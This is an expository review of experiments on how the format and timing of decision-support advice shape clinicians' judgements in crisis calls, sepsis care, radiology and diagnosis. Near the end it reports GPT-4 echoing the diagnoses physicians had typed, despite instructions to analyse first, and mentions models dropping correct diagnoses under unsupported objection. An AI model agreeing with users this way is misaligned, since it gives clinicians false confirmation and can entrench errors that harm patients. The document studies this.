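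Within each pair, one group read a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other saw a flag for risk of violence in place of advice to call the police, and no flag in place of advice to call for medical help. The odds ratios below, with 95% confidence intervals, are for clinicians using the biased model. A ratio of 1 means the feature made no difference to the odds of calling the police.

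| Feature | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American rather than Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Muslim rather than religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Model favoured the police | – | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians who decided alone showed no detectable bias. Those given biased recommendations called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but those given biased flags did not. Untrained participants showed the same pattern, so clinical experience did not appear to protect against the bias.

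A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the groups differ. Adam and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two wordings in their main results, but their intervals allow a rough one. The biased model's effect on clinicians, measured by the odds ratio in the last row, was about 3.2 times as large with recommendations as with flags (interval roughly 1.8 to 6.0), which chance can't easily explain. The corresponding ratio is 1.9 (1.1 to 3.3) for the effect of being Muslim and 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) for the effect of being African-American. The evidence is good that clinicians followed flags less than recommendations, but much weaker that flags reduced the racial disparity.

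Following a tool less is an advantage only when the tool is wrong. Clinicians still responded to flags from the unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57, interval 1.04 to 2.38), though apparently less than to its recommendations (2.74). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because that model favoured calling the police implausibly often, which would be a sensible reason, but the experiment didn't test it. The calls also had no agreed right answers, so we can't tell how many good suggestions participants disregarded because they were presented as flags.

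### One sepsis treatment, several, or the ones to avoid

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) also expected less prescriptive advice to help doctors, but they found signs of the opposite. They recruited 228 critical-care physicians in the United States, mostly academics with more than five years' experience in intensive care. Each physician read four to six patient vignettes based on real records and, for each patient, chose one of 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. The plans formed a grid, with fluids (or drugs that remove fluid) along one side and vasopressors along the other.

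The tool found the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and calculated what share of them had died after each treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats. The first showed the treatment with the lowest death rate, the second showed the two or three treatments with the lowest rates as options to consider, and the third showed the one to three treatments with the highest rates as options to avoid. Every physician also treated one patient without advice. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the tool's output, had already rated every plan. A decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

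| Format | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only one difference between the formats was statistically significant. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment made optimal decisions more often than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). They also did so more often than physicians without advice (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons) and those who saw options to consider (p = 0.14), but these differences weren't significant. The researchers had originally planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal decisions. That analysis found the same single difference, but it was barely significant (p = 0.049).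 The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any format improved on unaided judgement, or that recommending one option is better than listing several.

The large difference between 56.3% and 31.8% mostly reflects how seldom physicians took the recommended plan. They chose it in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice. The question is how advice that was usually poor could have left their decisions no worse, and possibly better.

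### How poor advice led to good neighbouring plans

Sivaraman and colleagues examined how often physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one on the grid, meaning one that matched it on fluids or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. When the recommendation was poor, the share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although this rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09). When it was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The difference between these two shifts was significant. After poor advice, neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

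One vignette described Margaret Kim, a 63-year-old with a kidney infection, very low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians who saw the tool's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if she did not respond. The tool could not have recommended this plan because its options included no conditional treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues call such changes "advice adaptation", in which the recommendation prompts physicians to reconsider the patient and they then move their decision closer to the recommendation without fully adopting it.

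Physicians' own accounts partly support this. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that the advice made them second-guess their plan. Of the seven participants who wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, five had seen a single recommendation. Some physicians who saw several options complained that the suggestions contradicted one another.

But the same pattern could arise even if physicians didn't judge the quality of the advice. Suppose every physician moved one square toward the recommended plan. Those who would have chosen a neighbouring plan would land on the recommendation, and those starting two squares away would land on a neighbour. Without the tool, physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one almost twice as often when the recommendation was good (48.7%) as when it was poor (25.5%). The same one-square shift would therefore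 make neighbouring plans less common after good advice and more common after poor advice, as happened here. It would improve decisions whenever the best plan lay between the physician's own choice and the tool's, much as averaging two estimates helps when the truth lies between them.

The increase in physicians choosing the recommended plan itself did not differ detectably between good and poor advice, which also fits a uniform pull. The evidence comes from only six patients, and the published percentages imply that the single recommendation was good for about a third of decisions, probably two of the six cases. The fall from 48.7% to 21.3% may therefore depend on unusual features of those two cases. Recording each physician's plan before and after the advice would show whether they reassessed the case or only moved one square, but Sivaraman and colleagues compared different decisions with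 and without advice.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Adam and colleagues found that a direct recommendation did harm and a flag did not, but Sivaraman and colleagues got their best results with a direct recommendation. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because both groups found that naming an action makes clinicians more likely to take it. The studies differ mainly in what the clinicians could do next.

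Participants on the crisis line could only send medical help or call the police, so even someone half-persuaded by a recommendation to call the police had to choose one or the other. The critical-care physicians could accept the tool's fluid plan but change its vasopressor plan, and often did. Deciding whether to admit a patient is more like the crisis-line task, while choosing a dose is more like the sepsis grid.

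The errors also differed in how they could be detected. The biased model's suggestions depended on race and religion, but a single suggestion to call the police about an agitated man might not have looked wrong, so participants would have had to notice a pattern across eight calls. A poor sepsis plan could conflict with something the physician could see in the vignette, such as when the tool recommended more fluid for a patient who already had fluid in the lungs.

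The studies also measured different outcomes. Adam and colleagues measured whether race, religion and the model's suggestion influenced the decision, while Sivaraman and colleagues measured whether experts agreed with it. A physician can be strongly influenced by a recommendation and still choose well. A participant who ignores every flag will show no bias from the model but will also miss any benefit it could have provided.

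The formats in the sepsis experiment also gave physicians different information. Physicians who were told which treatments to avoid were not told which was best. Unaided physicians chose those treatments in only about 10% of decisions, so the warning was often about something they would not have done anyway. But when it wrongly named a good treatment, physicians' use of that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The only significant difference between formats therefore can't be called a framing effect, because the physicians being compared had different information.

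The recommendations labelled "direct" and "prescriptive" also differed in tone, which the labels don't show. The crisis-line recommendation was phrased as what participants "should" do. The sepsis recommendation was phrased as "a treatment plan you may want to consider", with an explanation that it was based on deaths among similar patients. In some ways this wording was closer to the crisis-line flag. An order to give the same treatment might have led more physicians to choose the recommended square and fewer to choose its neighbours, but no group received one.

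### Saved results and boxes on chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came closer to keeping the advice fixed. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI result in the first session, but in the other three they received a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" for each X-ray, supposedly from a different AI program each time. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves and used the same ones in all three sessions. They deliberately made 12 verdicts wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

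In one session the radiologists believed the hospital would save the AI's result in the patient's file, and in another they believed the hospital would delete it. In the last session they again believed the hospital would save the result, but a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's verdict was "abnormal". Their error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI verdicts were as follows.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
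|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Missed cancers rose significantly in all three AI sessions. Practice is unlikely to explain this, since radiologists who see the same images again should, if anything, miss fewer cancers. This experiment compares each radiologist's readings with and without AI, which Dratsch's mammography experiment did not, so it is direct evidence that wrong advice caused errors.

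The differences between the formats are less certain. Saving the result led to more needless scans than deleting it (p = 0.03), but the difference in missed cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.13). With the box, radiologists missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04), but the difference in needless scans was not significant (p = 0.19). The researchers analysed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had seen through the cover story. Each of the five read four cancers per session, so the apparent benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

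The benefit is also odd because the AI had called the X-rays with the four missed cancers normal, so none of them had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every image three times, so repeated reading could also explain the benefit. Changing the order for half of the readers would have separated the two explanations.

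Whether a hospital saves the AI's result does not affect whether the patient has cancer, but a radiologist may later have to explain why she rejected a saved result that turned out to be right. The extra scans are therefore a better candidate for an effect of format alone than anything in the sepsis experiment. There were few of them, but the radiologists faced no real legal risk, so the effect could be larger in practice.

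### Praise and warnings for computer-aided detection

A hospital can also change how it introduces the tool while keeping every result the same. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this with software that draws a red box around suspicious areas of a mammogram. In each of three experiments, 40 people from a university's participant pool looked for masses that the researchers had copied onto normal mammograms. Their only training in reading mammograms was a short lesson at the start. Half read about the benefits of the boxes and half about their drawbacks.

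In the first experiment, one group read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, while the other read that they are likely to cause missed cancers if used incorrectly. The two groups performed alike. Both missed more masses when a box marked the wrong place and raised more false alarms when a box appeared on a mammogram with no mass.

The second experiment used much stronger messages. The benefits group was told that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and was instructed to use them. The costs group was told that the boxes were often incorrect and instructed, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When a box was wrong, the costs group now missed fewer cancers (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms (p = 0.03) than the benefits group. When a box was right, the two groups missed similar numbers of cancers. In the third experiment, 10% of the mammograms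 contained a cancer, down from 50%. The costs group again raised fewer false alarms when a box was wrong (p = 0.005) but did not miss fewer cancers.

The messages affected both how well participants separated cancers from normal tissue (d′) and how readily they reported a cancer (c). In the second experiment, the costs group had a higher d′ when a box was wrong, with no detectable difference in c. When the box was right, the benefits group reported cancers more readily. In the third experiment, the benefits group reported cancers more readily overall. So the strong warning seems to have done more than make people reluctant to report cancers, and may have led them to search beyond the box, as Kunar and Watson had predicted.

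These messages, however, differed in content as well as wording. One included a claim that the boxes were often wrong and an instruction to ignore them. The claim was true. In the second experiment, 60 of the 105 boxes each participant saw (57%) marked a cancer, and in the third, 60 of 305 (about 20%) did. A participant who then paid less attention to the boxes was responding to relevant information about the tool.

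The evidence did not justify telling participants to ignore the boxes. In both experiments, a box appeared on 80% of the mammograms with a cancer and 25% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. Ignoring the boxes hurt these participants' performance little, perhaps because the researchers had chosen masses that were easy to recognize once someone looked at them. Radiologists face subtler cancers, so ignoring the boxes might hurt their performance more. The experiments also had no group with a neutral message, so praise that encouraged people to rely on the boxes may explain part of the gap.

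### When wording is itself evidence

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, object that Tversky and Kahneman's rule of invariance relies on the wrong kind of equivalence. "80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent, because each must be true if the other is. But a doctor's choice between them may depend on what the doctor believes, so the wording may give the patient extra information. Sher and McKenzie argue that the equivalence that matters is information equivalence, which holds only if the choice between two descriptions gives the listener no information relevant to the decision.

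Their argument takes one step of probability. Let C be some relevant condition, such as the treatment being better than usual. If speakers choose wording A more often when C is true than when it is false, then hearing A makes C more probable than hearing B does:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A doctor can be right to give more weight to an order than to a flag, even when the prediction about her patient is the same, if the wording is evidence of the tool's accuracy. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all hospital tools are accurate, and that developers write the messages as orders for 70% of the accurate tools and 40% of the inaccurate ones, and as flags for the rest. If a doctor sees an order from an unfamiliar tool, the chance that the tool is accurate is 0.35/0.55, or 64%. If she sees a flag, the chance is 0.15/0.45, or 33%. None of these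 studies measured how developers choose their wording.

Experimental evidence suggests that people make such inferences about ordinary descriptions. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) told students about a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Students who read the "made" version rated him more highly. Other students read one of the versions and guessed how a typical player performs. Their average guess was 42% of shots made after the "made" version and 49% after the "missed" version, so "made" suggested a better player relative to other players.

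The researchers then passed each guess to a new student, who read both descriptions of the player together, so the framing did not differ between these students. Those given guesses from the "made" group still rated the player more highly. This effect was about half as large as the original (0.40 standard deviations against 0.81), although the difference was not significant. Inferences about the typical player can therefore produce a framing effect without any difference in wording, but they may not account for all of the original effect.

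In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect, presumably because they had less to infer. By the same reasoning, doctors who know the usual survival rates should be less affected by survival and mortality frames. But in McNeil's lung-cancer experiment, physicians were affected as much as patients. Either the physicians did not know these rates well, or inference was not the main cause of the effect.

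Sher and McKenzie are less sure that their argument covers choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, such as the problem of the 600 people. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* raises a different objection to these problems, which is that "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, whereas the gamble states both outcomes. Adding the missing information radically changes the framing effect, so readers may not have understood the two versions as the same problem.

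McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) go further in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. They argue that a rational person need not have a complete ranking of her options. If she has no settled preference between two treatments, choosing one under one description and the other under another need not make either choice wrong. This applies to some of the sepsis decisions, because the experts gave the top rating to as many as four plans for a single patient. A physician who lets the tool's wording decide among top-rated plans does no harm by the experts' standard, but the argument does not justify letting the wording lead her to a plan they rated as dangerous.

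The argument from information has a limit in clinical work too. When every message from a tool has the same form, a doctor can't use the form to distinguish one patient from another. At most, the form is a clue to how good the tool is, and a doctor who has seen the tool's results on several hundred patients has much better evidence of that. Wording can be evidence about an individual patient only if it varies with something relevant, for example if a tool uses "strongly suggests" only above a certain probability. In the crisis-line experiment, each participant saw only one form of message. Participants could reasonably have guessed that someone chose the wording to reflect how good the tool was, and trusted its recommendations more as a result, but that guess would have been wrong because the researchers had assigned the wording at random.

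### An experiment that would hold the information fixed

An experiment to test this would have to use messages that are logically equivalent and give the same information. Researchers could show intensive-care doctors a tool's estimated death rate for every available treatment and the tool's measured accuracy on similar patients, and tell them all that the tool always recommends the treatment with the lowest estimate. Some doctors would then read "Give treatment A" and others "Treatment A has the lowest estimated death rate", and the rule would let them infer either sentence from the other.

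Doctors might still infer from the order that the people who wrote it trust the tool more. To remove that clue, the researchers would truthfully tell half of the doctors in each group that the wording was chosen at random. There is some reason to expect people to use this information. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners were competing, speakers stopped choosing frames that revealed the reference point, and listeners stopped drawing conclusions from them. Every doctor would also estimate the tool's accuracy, so the researchers could see whether the wording had changed that belief.

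The study would also vary the patients and the quality of the advice, as in the crossed test, and have some doctors decide without the tool. Otherwise, a format that made doctors ignore all advice could be mistaken for one that protected them from bad advice. Each patient would have a range of possible treatments in one version and only two in another, to test whether the chance to compromise explains the difference between the sepsis and crisis-line results.

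The experiment would need to be larger than earlier ones. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as that between 56.3% and 47.9% optimal decisions, it would need about 550 decisions for each wording. This estimate assumes the decisions are independent, but each doctor makes several, so the real number would be higher.

If the order changes decisions only among doctors who don't know the sentence was chosen at random, they are probably treating the wording as a sign of how good the tool is. Giving them the tool's actual record would be the remedy. If the order has the same effect on doctors who know the choice was random, the effect can't be explained by what they infer about the tool, and the wording has changed their decisions without giving them a reason.

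## Whether clinicians should judge the case before they see the advice

A hospital can usually decide when a tool's advice appears, even if it can't control how accurate the advice is. Showing the advice first can bring up a diagnosis before the doctor has settled on another. Delaying it lets her form her own judgement, but by the time she sees the advice, she may no longer be looking for reasons to change her mind.

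The argument for judging first is that a doctor who has already seen the tool's figure can't give an independent estimate. Averaging the doctor's estimate with the tool's cancels out error only to the extent that their errors differ.

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, argue that doctors should see the advice before they judge the case. Physicians think of a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those first ideas determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A doctor who gets advice late may therefore have already made up her mind. If the tool works from information she has entered, her first idea may have shaped that information too. She also has to realize that she needs help. In a trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, junior doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2%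 of the time.

### How a leading diagnosis changes the evidence

Predecisional distortion occurs when people who are still deciding interpret new information in favour of the option they are leaning toward. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has a 60% chance of heart failure and a 40% chance of chronic lung disease. Four more findings fit both diseases equally well, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her estimate should stay at 60%. If she instead treats each finding as 1.3 times as probable in heart failure as in lung disease, her estimate rises to 81%.

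To measure distortion, researchers need to know how doctors would rate the same finding if they didn't already favour a diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues measured it in 2012 with three written cases, which Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer reused in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2014). Each case has two competing diagnoses, such as depression and diabetes in a patient with fatigue. Half of the doctors first see three findings that favour one diagnosis, and the rest see three that favour the other. They then see neutral findings one at a time. After each one, they rate how much it supports the diagnoses and update their estimate of which is more likely. A control group rates the same findings in scrambled order, each attached to a different patient, so that they can't build up a preference for one diagnosis. The difference between the two groups'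 ratings is the distortion.

The 2012 study used a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other. It found distortion, though among the smallest reported for any group. But a single scale can't show whether doctors exaggerate the evidence for the leading diagnosis or play down the evidence for its rival, so Nurek and colleagues used a separate scale from 0 to 10 for each diagnosis. The 96 steered doctors rated findings 0.89 points lower as support for the trailing diagnosis than the 43 controls did (interval 0.64 to 1.14). Their ratings for the leading diagnosis were only 0.20 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A second study compared doctors' ratings with their own control ratings, taken a month apart, and found consistent results.

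Some of this marking down may be reasonable, because how much a finding matters can depend on the other findings. If a patient has already described low mood, her wish to do nothing in the evening but watch television may be weaker evidence of diabetes. The third case allows a stricter test because, by the end, doctors steered in opposite directions have seen the same findings in a different order. A difference in their final diagnoses could not come from the findings themselves.

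Distortion helps explain why late advice might fail. A tool that names a rival diagnosis offers evidence for the one a doctor already thinks less likely, and these doctors discounted such evidence. But early advice could cause distortion as well as prevent it. If a tool shows a single diagnosis with high confidence before the doctor has read the case, it could steer her just as the three opening findings did.

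### Early lists in general practice

In their 2014 trial, Kostopoulou and colleagues gave doctors lists of possible diagnoses without singling out any as the most likely. They asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to diagnose nine simulated patients online. One group had no help. Another saw a list of 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, before asking any questions. The third gave a diagnosis and a plan first, then saw a list of the diagnoses their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answers.

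The GPs were right in 63% of cases without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. The early list multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.31 compared with no help (interval 1.03 to 1.66), or about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The late list's effect was not significant (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.88 to 1.37).

The trial doesn't establish that early lists work better than late ones, because the researchers compared each with no help, not with the other. The published figures imply that the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.2 times as high with the early list as with the late one, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.5. The lists also differed in content, since the late one left out any diagnoses that the GP's questions had ruled out. Every early list contained the correct diagnosis, so the trial can't show what happens when an early list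 omits it.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a more realistic setting in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*. Thirty-four GPs used their usual record system while seeing six actors playing patients. On a different day, they saw six other actors, this time with a tool built into the record system that listed possible diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3% with the tool (odds ratio 1.41, interval 1.13 to 1.77). The GPs' average certainty also rose, from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, although they were still wrong in about four consultations out of ten.

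The session with the tool always came second, so practice could explain some of the gain. The researchers rejected that explanation because accuracy did not rise significantly from case to case within either session. But they estimated that the odds of being correct rose 10% with each case in the first session. If that continued for six more cases, the odds would multiply by about 1.8, which is more than the tool's apparent effect. The tool also required GPs to record symptoms during the consultation, which alone might make a doctor more thorough. They entered about 12 items per patient with the tool, compared with fewer than two without it.

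### Finding one's own diagnosis on the list

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, tried to find out why early lists help. They expected a list to make doctors less certain of their first idea and more willing to change it. In their first experiment, 194 family doctors each diagnosed two written cases, one with a list and one without. The doctors changed their initial diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with the list and 46.9% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

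In the second experiment, 248 doctors could request up to seven further findings, which Kourtidis and colleagues had chosen to favour no diagnosis. Doctors who had seen a list rated these findings as more supportive of their initial diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suspected that doctors were using the list to confirm their own answer, so they gave a new group a list without the most likely diagnosis. They compared only doctors who had started with that diagnosis.

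| What the doctor saw | Changed the initial diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
| List that included her diagnosis | 9.4% |
| List without her diagnosis | 18.9% |

The difference between the two lists was significant (odds ratio 2.14, interval 1.14 to 4.03). Removing the doctor's diagnosis from the list only returned the rate to what it was with no list, so the suggested alternatives seem to have had little effect. A long list of common diseases will include most sensible guesses, right or wrong, so a doctor learns little from seeing her own guess there. The researchers recruited the groups separately instead of assigning doctors to them at random, which weakens the evidence. The extra findings were also neutral, so keeping the first diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake.

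These results conflict with the earlier trials less directly than they seem to. Kourtidis and colleagues called their suggestions early, but doctors typed a diagnosis and rated their certainty before the list appeared. In the earlier trials, GPs saw the early list before committing to anything. Because doctors gave a diagnosis first, the three experiments more closely resemble the late-list group in those trials, which did not clearly benefit either. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that stating a diagnosis may have made doctors reluctant to change it. The new experiments were also shorter and less realistic, and doctors may have taken them less seriously.

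Advice can still be useful after clinicians have judged the case. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a 2006 study of Isabel, reports that participants added at least one clinically important diagnosis after consulting the program in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%). They removed no clinically significant diagnoses, but they dropped important tests from their plans in 44 episodes.

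### Dog X-rays read before or after the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI gave a probability for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing it and could then revise their reading. The study treated the majority opinion of at least ten other radiologists as the correct answer.

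| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Flagged findings reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists tend to agree. The percentages are high partly because only 7% of the findings were present.

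Radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately followed it more, whether it was right or wrong. At face value, they gained two points of accuracy when it was right and lost four when it was wrong. Showing the advice immediately would then reduce accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong 6% of the time. However, the standard errors are as large as four points, so the one-third figure is only an illustration.

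Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off also tests whether the flag itself influenced the radiologists. A finding at 59% and one at 61% are almost equally likely to be present, but the AI flags only the second. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. In the other group, the figures were 25% and 40%. That group based nearly all its answers on unaided readings, so its 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the images. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, and the flag seems to account for much of that difference. In a later analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that order made little difference for flagged findings that needed immediate care.

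The radiologists who read first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and changed only about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. The AI alone was 94% accurate, and the published percentages imply that it was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. Reading first protected these radiologists from the AI's mistakes but also left many of their own uncorrected.

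### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

Late advice had much more influence in a trial of a conversational tool reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, first released as a preprint). The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis and tested it with 70 US physicians. The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh, Gallo and colleagues had used. One group pasted in each case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted in the case with their answers, and then had to keep or revise them. The AI could also produce a summary that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticized each one.

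The journal version, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gives these average scores for diagnostic reasoning:

| Condition | Score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources, no AI | 75% | 146 |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 146 |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The first row shows the answers that physicians in the second-opinion group gave before they consulted the AI, so some of their improvement could come from thinking about the case again. Even so, they clearly responded to the advice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Unlike these physicians, the veterinary radiologists had no summary of disagreements and did not have to reconsider each answer, which may be why they changed so little.

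The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16), but this was a secondary result in a trial the researchers describe as exploratory. They also assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, and their main analysis did not account for differences between sessions, so the true uncertainty may be greater. The groups differed in more than order, because the comparative summary appeared automatically in the second-opinion group and was optional in the other.

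### What happens when the tool sees the doctor's answer

While reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI's analysis often resembled what the physician had just typed, even though the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. To check, they sampled 29 cases from each group, all from the same two vignettes, and compared the AI's diagnoses with the three that a physician in the second-opinion group had initially given. The AI's output included all three in 48% of the second-opinion cases, where it had received them, and in 3% of the first-opinion cases, where it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

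That is about 14 of 29 cases against one of 29. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but two vignettes can't show how large it would be in general. The researchers did not report whether the shared diagnoses were correct. An AI that picks up a good idea from the physician may give a better answer, but its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right, because it would probably have agreed with her anyway.

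Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of her diagnosis. A tool that works without her answer lists the same diagnosis 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise her confidence to 82%. If the tool is given her answer first, it might list her diagnosis 96% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. The ratio falls to 1.2, and agreement should raise her confidence to only 64%. A doctor who doesn't know that her answer influenced the tool's list could easily become 82% sure anyway.

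Judging the case first protects a doctor from the tool's influence, but if she types her judgement in, the tool is more likely to list her diagnosis. The results from Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that this could make an error harder to correct. Doctors in their study changed a diagnosis about half as often when it appeared on the tool's list, so seeing her own diagnosis there may make a doctor less willing to give it up.

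In this trial, the doctor's answer evidently influenced the tool's even though the tool was told to ignore it. A hospital could instead have the doctor record her judgement where the tool can't read it until it has given its own answer. The tool could then compare the two answers and criticize her reasoning. She could still influence the tool's answer if she chooses which findings to enter. Etchells, for example, entered four findings about the man who lost his leg, and none of them concerned the pulse in his foot. A list drawn from the patient's record and the reason for the visit, as in the 2017 simulation, depends less on what the doctor already suspects. Larger tests are needed to measure how much a clinician's wording can change a model's answer.

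### The cost in time

In two studies, judging the case first added at most about a minute and a half per case on average. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray, whether they read it first or saw the AI's advice immediately. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's advice first, but the difference was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. At that rate, judging first would add about half an hour to a day with 20 patients as complicated as those in the vignettes.

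Clinicians may object to the extra step of judging a case first, even when it takes no longer. The veterinary radiologists who read the images first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, and found the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36%. Ophthalmologists have also objected to slower workflows. Showing a list early also appears to lengthen consultations slightly. In the 2017 simulation, they averaged 14.4 minutes with the tool and 13.7 without, but the difference was not significant.

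A hospital can require a provisional reading before the advice is shown for some patients and not others. The extra minute this takes is easier to justify when a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm, or when the tool has a poor record with similar patients. When the case is routine and the tool is accurate, Fogliato and colleagues' results give little reason to insist on a provisional reading.

### A comparison that would settle the order question

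None of these studies changes only the order in which doctors judge the case and see the advice. A better experiment would randomly assign doctors to four groups. The first would see the tool's advice before judging the case. The second would judge the case without telling the tool their answer, then see the advice. The third would judge the case and type their answer into the tool before seeing the advice. The fourth would judge the case and then reconsider it without advice, to show how often doctors change their minds anyway.

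The first two groups would see identical advice, so a difference between them would be an effect of order. A difference between the second and third would show the effect of letting the tool read the doctor's answer. The advice would need to be wrong in some cases. It should sometimes be a single diagnosis and sometimes a longer list, because a list may widen the search while a single diagnosis narrows it. Researchers would count both the errors doctors corrected and the correct diagnoses they gave up.

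Such an experiment would have to be large. Everett and colleagues planned for 225 cases to detect a ten-point difference between two groups. The number of cases rises with the square of the precision needed, so detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,500 cases for each comparison.

Vignettes also give every doctor the same findings, so they exclude one of the main ways early advice could help, which is by changing what doctors ask the patient. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, a trial protocol from 2023, describes a design that would work with real patients. Emergency departments alternate between periods with and without Isabel, in random order. Departments could alternate in the same way between periods when doctors see the advice first and periods when they judge the case first, provided that someone later establishes what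 disease each patient had.

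## Whether the clinician's own wording changes what the tool advises

Much of the text a language model works from comes from the clinician. If a doctor adds "probably heart failure" to a case description, her opinion becomes part of the input, alongside the patient's pulse and swollen ankles. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 often listed the diagnoses a physician had just entered, but that check covered only two vignettes. Several studies from 2026 tested the effect in thousands of simulated consultations. Some also measured how often a model drops a correct diagnosis when someone objects without offering a new finding.

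A tool can reasonably use the doctor's opinion, because her leading diagnosis may reflect something she didn't type, such as how ill the patient looks. But if it does, its agreement is weaker evidence for her diagnosis than independent agreement would be.

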